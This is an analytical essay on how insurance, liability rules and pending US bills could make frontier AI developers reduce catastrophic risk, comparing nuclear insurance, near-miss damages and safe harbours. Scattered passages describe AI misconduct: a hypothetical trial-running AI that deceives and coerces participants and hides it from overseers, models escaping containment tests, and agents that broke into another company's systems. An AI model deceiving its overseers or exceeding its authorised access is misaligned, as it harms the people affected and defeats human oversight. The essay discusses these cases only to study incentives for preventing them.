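Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers came to rely on long questionnaires instead of inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had set it up badly. Insurers that wanted a closer look risked losing customers to less demanding competitors.

Insurers set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry. If a company spends $100,000 on security that prevents $300,000 of insured losses, but its premium stays the same, the insurer saves $300,000 while the company bears the cost.

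Insurers also had little evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because lawyers kept the findings of investigations confidential. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, many insurers doubled or tripled their premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers mostly helped their customers limit their liability rather than their risk. They expect insurers to do the same for AI companies by supplying lawyers and demanding symbolic safeguards. They make an exception for visible and frequent accidents, such as self-driving car crashes.

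Cyber insurance has nevertheless been profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but the industry still paid out only 32.4% of its premiums that year, according to Trout. Insurers can predict their total losses well enough to make money without knowing which customers are careful.

### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout, who works for AIUC, agrees that insurers often fail as regulators and tries to explain when they succeed. He expects the most from them when a company could cause a catastrophe that mainly hurts people other than its customers, because its customers then do little to punish carelessness. It helps if the insurer covers a few large companies, since a thorough inspection costs little compared with a policy worth billions. It also helps if the insurer specialises in one industry and has little competition, so that a rival can't win business by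 offering laxer checks.

He also wants clear and preferably strict liability. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by hiding evidence of carelessness, while under strict liability it has to prevent accidents to do so. A monopoly insurer might even resist better safety standards under negligence, because courts would then expect more of all its customers.

Cyber insurance met few of these conditions. Insurance for fuel tanks in Michigan also met few of them, yet leaks fell after premiums began to reflect risk. Those insurers competed for many small customers. They succeeded largely because they could find out how old a tank was and knew that new double-walled tanks were safer. Insurers of frontier AI would have a few large developers to inspect, but no AI safeguard is as well understood as a double-walled tank.

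Trout proposes a law requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover each for specified catastrophes. Insurers couldn't exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and developers couldn't use captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Developers would therefore have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would have to make insurers pool their money. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is less than two days' revenue for OpenAI at the rate of about $10 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026.

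With $2 billion of cover, a well-informed developer in Ramakrishnan's example would still choose the basic safety regime, because it would cost $80 million and the advanced one $85 million. But Trout is more worried about founders who underestimate the danger. If a founder thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size, having no safety regime seems to cost $10 million and the basic regime $15 million, so the company adopts none. When an insurer charges for the true risk, having no regime costs $50 million and the basic one $35 million. The premium works because the founder has to pay it even if she doesn't believe the estimate behind it.

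Insurers can do this only if they can estimate the risk better than the founder can. Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that a government agency would find the risk just as hard to estimate, and that an insurer can demand a safeguard without knowing exactly what it is worth. Crude premiums based on a company's size could at least discourage it from expanding too fast. These points are reasonable, but an insurer that demands the wrong safeguard will only produce more defensive behaviour. Trout's employer might also gain from compulsory insurance.

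### How America insures nuclear power

Trout's main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after utilities refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The scheme has changed since then, but its main steps, as described by Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, and in his later work, are these:

1. The law channels liability for a serious accident to the plant's operator and removes most of the defences it could otherwise raise. Victims know whom to pursue, and insurers don't have to cover the same accident for every supplier.
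2. It caps the total. Kierans and colleagues explain that the cap equals the most insurance available to the industry.
3. Each operator must buy a first layer of cover, now about $500 million, from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
4. If an accident costs more, all the operators in the country contribute to a second layer, now worth about $15 billion. Congress added this in 1975.
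5. The government stands behind both layers.
6. The pool's nuclear engineers inspect each plant regularly and can add a surcharge to its premium.

Trout argues that a high liability cap with compulsory insurance puts more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance, because bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway. This holds only if the cap is well above the company's assets. A cap of about $15 billion would reduce what Alphabet has to lose, because its assets are worth far more than that.

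### What the nuclear record can show

Insurers seem able to tell safer nuclear plants from more dangerous ones. Their surcharges correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private.

They may also have been less complacent than the government. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. An official estimate from 1975 was one in every 20,000 years. With a hundred reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years, compared with every 200 years under the official estimate. Trout cites a 1992 review of past incidents that found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

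But American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, and a rate of one per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. Either plants became much safer or the premiums included a large margin for uncertainty. An insurer that overestimates the danger can make a company too cautious, but with a risk this large, that is probably better than underestimating it.

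The good record after 1979 doesn't prove that insurance made plants safer, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also shut down dangerous plants, and there were no similar uninsured American plants to compare them with. Insurers were already covering plants in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators had also faced the prospect of paying for one another's accidents since 1975, but this had not led them to police one another.

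US nuclear utilities began to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island meltdown, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and a mutual insurer that requires its members to join the institute. The institute inspects plants and spreads good practice. It once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by telling the board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about warnings the two had ignored. This is good evidence that an industry can police itself.

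CSIS adds that nuclear accidents can happen at about a hundred known sites under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a strong objection to insuring all those businesses the way nuclear plants are insured, but it matters less for Trout's plan, which covers only a few developers. A bigger difficulty is that AI changes quickly, while a reactor's design changes little in decades. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so an inspector's report could be out of date before the policy expires.

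### The state as insurer of last resort

No private insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Governments usually help the victims of disasters, so they already insure the largest AI risks without charging for it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that they charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run. If experts thought a run had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the fee would be $1 billion.

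The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. People who expect most others to be honest earn the most by being honest themselves. The government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, so that the developer isn't tempted to understate the risk.

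The fees could pay for safety research, with the government adding the most to projects that several developers support. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave $4 million.

This method can reveal what experts believe about the danger, but they may be wrong because nobody has measured it. The fee might also fail to reward safety. Trout complains that the government's old fees for nuclear plants depended only on each plant's maximum power, so operators couldn't lower their fees by being careful. But he suggests basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Unless the survey also took account of each developer's safeguards, the fee would encourage smaller models more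 than safer ones. Trout recognises that the scheme would be a tax, not insurance, for a catastrophe that the government couldn't pay for or that nobody survived.

### Which AI risks could insurers discipline?

Insurers should do best with accidents that are frequent and mostly independent, such as crashes of self-driving cars or billing errors by AI agents, because they can count the losses and see whose systems cause fewer. But more liability insurance isn't always worth its cost. In an abstract posted by Robinette, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health or other insurance, so strict liability would make AI companies insure the same injuries again and pass the cost on to customers. People could end up worse off even if strict liability prevented some accidents. His objection is weaker for a catastrophe, which could exhaust victims' own insurers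 too.

Insurers could help with rare accidents costing up to perhaps $20 billion if the law required developers to buy insurance and to let the insurers' engineers test unreleased models. Trout and colleagues suggest using the test results in place of missing accident records. If a model escapes from 30 of 1,000 containment tests and its successor escapes from three, the insurer has a good reason to lower the premium, though it still wouldn't know how much damage an escape would do.

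Insurers have little control over a model that anyone can download, because they can't inspect what strangers do with it or cancel their access. They also can't set a sensible premium for a danger that nobody has thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism coverage in commercial policies at no extra charge.

An insurer that covers only the first $20 billion of losses could still reduce the risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe if small and large disasters would both begin with an AI escaping containment, because it would then have reason to demand better containment. But it would have no reason to demand a safeguard that only stops a $20 billion disaster from growing, because it would pay $20 billion either way.

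## Which liability rules would reward real risk reduction?

Once a disaster would cost more than a developer owns, the developer saves nothing by making it smaller and very little by making it less likely. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer with $5 billion in assets expects to pay only $50,000. A better liability rule would reward the developer for lowering the chance of catastrophe, not for merely looking careful.

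### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay earlier, after accidents small enough for them to cover. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. If a court found that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, the expected harm would be $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

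These figures make the developer pay for the whole risk only if the small accident was bound to happen. If it had a 10% chance beforehand, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. To correct for this, the court has to divide by the chance of the near miss. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, and q the chance of a near miss that the developer can pay for. The extra damages should be

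D = p × L / q.

In the example of the $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm (p × L) is $100 million. If the same flaw has a 1% chance of causing a near miss, the damages for the near miss (D) are $10 billion. The developer with $5 billion couldn't pay all of that, but a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $50 million, a thousand times its expected loss from the catastrophe itself.

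The award depends on p, the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would justify an award of $100 billion, while an estimate of 1 in a million would justify $1 billion. A tenfold disagreement about the chance of a near miss also changes the award tenfold.

The table shows how different precautions would affect a developer rich enough to pay. It compares an award that legislators have fixed at $10 billion with one that a court recalculates from the developer's actual risks.

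| Precaution | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of near miss | Expected damages, fixed award | Expected damages, recalculated award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | $100m | $100m |
| Halves both risks | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5% | $50m | $50m |
| Halves only the risk of a near miss | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | $50m | $100m |
| Halves only the risk of catastrophe | 1 in 200,000 | 1% | $100m | $50m |

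The recalculated award always rewards the right precaution, but the court has to know both probabilities. The fixed award works when the same flaw causes both small and large accidents. Otherwise it rewards the developer for preventing small accidents but not for preventing the catastrophe.

Weil admits that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may do little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. He would therefore allow extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger. A court could often judge this without a precise value for p. If the drug trial had gone wrong because of a mistyped dose, double-checking the doses would have prevented the injuries but done nothing about a deceptive system, so the developer would owe only ordinary damages. If the system had deceived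 its overseers, fixing the deception might have reduced both dangers.

### Hidden incidents, uncertain estimates and missing warnings

A developer can also reduce its known near misses by concealing them. Suppose it notices that its model has briefly broken into another company's system, and thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone else will find out. If the award is $10 billion whether the developer reports the incident or someone else discovers it, hiding it costs an expected $3 billion and reporting it costs $10 billion. To make reporting less expensive than hiding, the law would have to charge a developer that reports promptly less than $3 billion, or one caught concealing an incident more than about $33 billion. Developers disclosed many incidents voluntarily in 2026, but they would probably disclose far fewer if each one led to a $10 billion award.

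Weil responds to doubts about the estimates by arguing that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, even if nobody states it. He adds that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. He is right about the first point, but some policies depend on the estimate less than others. A regulator can require containment whether it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Under Weil's rule, the same difference would change the award from $100 billion to $1 billion. Judges might also exclude forecasts of catastrophe because the forecasts have no known error rate, which would leave the jury without the estimate it needs. And although jurors learn from seeing a failure, they also exaggerate how predictable it was, as Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment showed.

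The law of punitive damages is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove against an AI company. The Supreme Court also indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the compensatory damages. If a near miss caused $10 million of compensable harm, a limit of nine times would allow $90 million in punitive damages, less than a hundredth of the $10 billion the formula requires.

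Weil notes that some precedents support larger multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would harm is outside the case, so this limit may be harder to get around than the limit on multiples.

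State courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, as Weil points out, but they can't remove a constitutional limit. Legislators could avoid the rules on punitive damages by making the developer pay the extra money to the state as a civil penalty, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply. Weil prefers legislation because companies change their behaviour only if they expect to be liable, and the courts may take too long to create that expectation.

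Near misses may rarely precede some catastrophes, which would make the necessary awards too large for any developer to pay. In the example, if the chance of a near miss were 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if developers and their insurers are confident that near misses will be rare. He also concedes that liability can't reach some causes of harm. If one company publishes a model, rivals learn from it, and another developer cuts corners to stay ahead, no court would hold the first company responsible for the other developer's accident.

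### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts ask whether it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Experts disagree about whether frontier AI meets this test, so a plaintiff couldn't count on a judge to classify it as abnormally dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, which the institute summarizes in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The harm could come from a single event or add up over any 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations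 to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm.

Only the companies that train or control these models would be liable. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Contracts that make customers reimburse the developer would be void, which would block one of the cheapest ways for developers to cut their liability costs without reducing the risk.

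One of Ramakrishnan's two objections to strict liability is that the dangerous activity is hard to define. Ramakrishnan calls AI models "polymathic and protean", because the same model can serve as a tutor, a programmer and a scientific researcher. If legislators classed all of these uses as abnormally dangerous, they would burden the harmless ones, and if they listed only the dangerous uses, the list would soon be out of date. The model bill mostly avoids this problem by basing liability on the resulting harm. It covers an AI model that helps to start a pandemic but not one that gives a bad answer about medicine. The bill's computing threshold is less satisfactory, because a developer could escape the bill altogether by training a dangerous model with slightly less computing power.

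His other objection is that strict liability can drive out services worth more than the harm they cause, as in the example of medicine doses. How serious this is depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a tool that finds software flaws earns its developer $50 million, saves other people $400 million and carries a 5% chance of a $2 billion disaster. A developer liable for the disaster would expect to pay $100 million and would withdraw the tool, even though it is worth $350 million to society net of the expected harm. But if the same $100 million of expected harm came from a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, a developer with $5 billion would expect to pay only $50,000 and would keep selling the tool. Strict liability is therefore most likely to suppress useful products when the possible harm is a few billion dollars, and it has little effect on either the products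 or the risk when the possible harm is a catastrophe of the largest kind.

Weil argues that strict liability is at least easier to apply, since a court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. The law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, at a September 2026 hearing covered by Roll Call. But strict liability wouldn't make causation any easier to prove. The model bill would make a developer that releases a downloadable model strictly liable for five years for any catastrophe it could reasonably have foreseen, including one caused by a modified version. This would give developers a reason to be careful about releasing such models, but victims would still have to prove which model the criminal had used.

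### An Illinois bill that would have removed liability

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes one such bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, even if the model had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

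SB 3444 would have removed liability at almost the same point where the Future of Life Institute's bill would make it strict. The table shows what a developer with $5 billion in assets would owe for property damage under each bill, assuming courts can tell whether it took reasonable care. "Careless" here means negligent but not reckless.

| Rule | Careful developer, $900m of damage | Careful developer, $1.1bn | Careless developer, $900m | Careless developer, $1.1bn | Careless developer, $200bn |
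|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence alone | $0 | $0 | $900m | $1.1bn | $5bn |
| With the institute's bill | $0 | $1.1bn | $900m | $1.1bn | $5bn |
| With SB 3444 | $0 | $0 | $900m | $0 | $0 |

Under SB 3444, the careless developer would be $900 million better off if its accident grew by $200 million. It would have little financial reason to keep the accident small, though no company would make one worse on purpose. Under the institute's bill, a careful developer could save $1.1 billion by preventing $200 million of damage, which might lead to some defensive spending on accidents close to the threshold. Neither bill gives a developer a reason to reduce a disaster from $200 billion to $50 billion if $50 billion would already bankrupt it.

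In Ramakrishnan's example of a $5 billion developer and a $200 billion catastrophe, SB 3444 would probably have led the developer to adopt only the basic safety regime, because having no regime might well be reckless and the basic one costs just $10 million. The risk of catastrophe would then be 1%, compared with 0.5% under ordinary negligence law if the developer knew the court would require the advanced regime.

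OpenAI said it supported the bill's approach because the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, saying transparency legislation should "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, since companies doing highly dangerous things are usually liable whatever their state of mind. Weil, who has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible." In April 2026, experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

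Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make developers liable for death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress that their models cause to children. Families were already suing over these harms, so the bill would add liability for them while addressing catastrophes through disclosure.

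### When is a published report a real precaution?

SB 3444 required a safety plan but, as Munis notes, had no means of enforcing it. A developer could have gained protection worth hundreds of millions of dollars by writing a plan that didn't change its practices.

Suppose a detailed safety report costs $1 million to prepare, and outside researchers who read it have a 5% chance of finding a flaw whose repair would prevent $100 million of expected harm. The report is a real precaution because its expected benefit is $5 million. A vague report that researchers can't use has no public benefit. But if either report would give the developer $50 million worth of legal protection, the developer will publish whichever is cheaper and less embarrassing.

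Disclosing a product's flaws is more useful if readers can act on the information. The RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill (text on congress.wiki), would protect developers from liability for errors an AI product makes while a professional is using it to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish and maintain documents describing the product's limitations, known ways of failing and appropriate uses. They would still be liable for recklessness. A doctor who reads that a model often misses a certain tumour can order another scan. The same documents would do much less to prevent an engineered pandemic, because no doctor or lawyer would be checking the model's output before it harmed people.

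A demanding safe harbour could reduce risk more than a vague standard of care. The $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example won't adopt the advanced safety regime if it thinks a jury is more than 40% likely to hold it liable anyway. If a statute guaranteed protection to any developer that adopted the regime, the developer would pay the $50 million it costs, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

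Under the same statute, the developer would not adopt the comprehensive regime for $200 million, because it could stay outside the safe harbour, choose the basic regime and expect to pay $60 million in total. A safe harbour is worth no more to a company than the liability it removes. Legislators who want to attach expensive conditions to a safe harbour must therefore first ensure that developers face large costs without it, for example by adding near-miss damages or compulsory insurance.

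The conditions for protection from liability would also have to lower the risk, and choosing them is difficult in a field that changes every few months. A developer might have to give independent testers access to a model before release and fix the problems they find. The protection could expire when a much more capable model appears, so that a developer couldn't stay immune by following an obsolete checklist.

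### Damages for failing to investigate

Legislators could counter the incentive to avoid testing by increasing damages when a developer failed to run a reasonable test or refused to let outside evaluators run it.

In the earlier example of a $1 million test for a dangerous flaw, the developer expected to pay $2 million if it skipped the test and $4.5 million if it ran the test and could only partly fix the flaw. To make testing cheaper than skipping it, courts would have to multiply the damages for the untested model by more than 2.25. The victims of a $1 billion accident would then receive more than $2.25 billion.

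Multiplying damages adds nothing once the developer is bankrupt, so the extra damages would have to be imposed for smaller accidents. Those damages would encourage developers to test for catastrophic dangers only if the same dangers also caused smaller accidents.

Broad extra damages could also encourage wasteful testing. After an accident, a lawyer can always think of one more test, so developers might order unnecessary tests, as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary scans. It would be safer for a regulator to name the tests in advance, or to name the evaluators who must have access. A court can find out fairly easily whether an approved evaluator had access, but would struggle to judge whether the company's own staff had looked hard enough. But if developers chose and paid the evaluators themselves, they would have reason to prefer undemanding ones.

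Ramakrishnan's proposal for a "malfunction doctrine" would also give developers less to gain from ignorance of risks. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further evidence that the developer had been careless. A company hacked by an AI agent could therefore sue without first finding an internal document that identified the missing safeguard. Product liability law already has a similar rule.

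In the testing example, victims of the untested model win only 20% of the time. If the malfunction doctrine raised their chance of winning above 45%, while the chance for victims of a tested model stayed at 60%, the developer would run the test. But the doctrine would probably help both groups, and the developer gains from testing only if the doctrine narrows the gap between their chances enough. The doctrine also wouldn't raise damages above the actual harm, so by itself it would make the developer pay for the near miss but not for the catastrophe that might have happened.

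### Rules that apply before any harm

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce their models' risks.

Weil replies that regulators know less about frontier AI than the companies do. Regulators can make companies follow established practices but can't easily make them look for new ones. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe, so only a ban on models above some level of capability could guarantee safety. But regulators can still require a test, preserve the evidence or stop a release after a bad result. Weil himself thinks direct regulation may be necessary for open models and for protection against hacking by foreign governments.

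One advantage of a fine is that a regulator can collect it while the company still has money. Under strict liability, Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer prefers the basic regime, at $60 million, to the comprehensive one, at $205 million. If a regulator required the comprehensive regime and caught every violation, a fine of more than $145 million would change the developer's choice. The fine would reach that level in nearly five months at $1 million a day, or in eight days at $20 million a day.

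Members of Congress have proposed penalties of both sizes, though for breaking different rules. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Rep. Lieu's office. His office also says that the government could order a complete shutdown, and that companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including the model itself. Preserving the model matters for liability too, because a victim's expert could then examine it even if the company had since replaced it.

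A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Such a programme could discover dangers that a developer has no financial reason to look for.

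*Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. This would keep officials from blocking useful models over minor concerns. But a speculative catastrophe may not look imminent until it is too late to stop, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how officials and judges interpreted "imminent."

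### Liability bills in Congress

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law from 1986, fits AI agents badly. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Ohm told senators that reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the present law. President Trump has said, according to Eastland, that the department should intervene if models get out of hand, but this gap in the law would make that harder.

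Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to close the gap. Their bill would make AI companies civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents, and they had introduced it by 1 October 2026, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Its name is the AI Agent Accountability Act, and its main terms, as described by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, are these:

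- The operator of an agent would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

Murphy said that executives could go to prison. This would give managers a personal reason to prevent break-ins, and it would apply to small incidents as well as disasters. If a minor escape involves the same flaw as one that could do great damage, the bill would reward fixing it. Developers also couldn't protect themselves by not testing, since they would be liable for what they should have known. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks companies can hardly plead ignorance after several such incidents. The rule for operators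 is weaker in this respect, because it applies only to people who act knowingly.

The bill covers hacking, so it wouldn't apply to a model that helps someone make a biological virus. Its "reasonable safeguards" standard is also as vague as reasonable care. An executive who fears prosecution may approve safeguards that look good to a prosecutor but do little to reduce risk.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, is at an earlier stage. She released a discussion draft on 7 October, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Most victims of a catastrophe would be third parties, and so are most companies that an escaped agent breaks into. Easier lawsuits would make such break-ins more expensive for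 developers, but ordinary damages for a small break-in would still be tiny compared with the harm from the catastrophe it might have become. Also on 7 October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a broader framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

An older bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products (Sen. Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Victims could bring federal claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that uses someone else's AI system could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer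 is available and solvent. This would keep most of the pressure on the developer, but its customers would remain exposed to liability if it couldn't pay, which would give them a reason to avoid models from developers with few assets.

### Would Congress displace state liability law?

Federal legislation could remove liability as well as add it. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

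In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering the risk that a model escapes oversight inside the company. They could pay up to $1 million for each day they violated the safety requirements. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state legislation into a maximum.

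The draft's wording seems to leave ordinary negligence law in place, since that law applies to everyone and doesn't specifically regulate AI. A state statute that imposed strict liability for training a frontier model would be more vulnerable. A developer could argue that the statute regulates development, and the state would have to reply that it only compensates victims. The Future of Life Institute's model bill could face this problem in any state that adopted it.

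Another draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would create a federal duty for developers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override certain state AI rules but let states set stronger protections. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) adds that the bill may leave a lot of room for general state laws, even though it aims to create a single rulebook.

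A "light-touch" federal framework described by The Fulcrum would weaken liability much more. Under it, Congress would avoid open-ended liability, and developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Like an exemption for suppliers, this would protect the company that is often best able to prevent the misuse. For example, a developer that left out a cheap filter for requests about biological weapons would owe nothing to the victims of that misuse.
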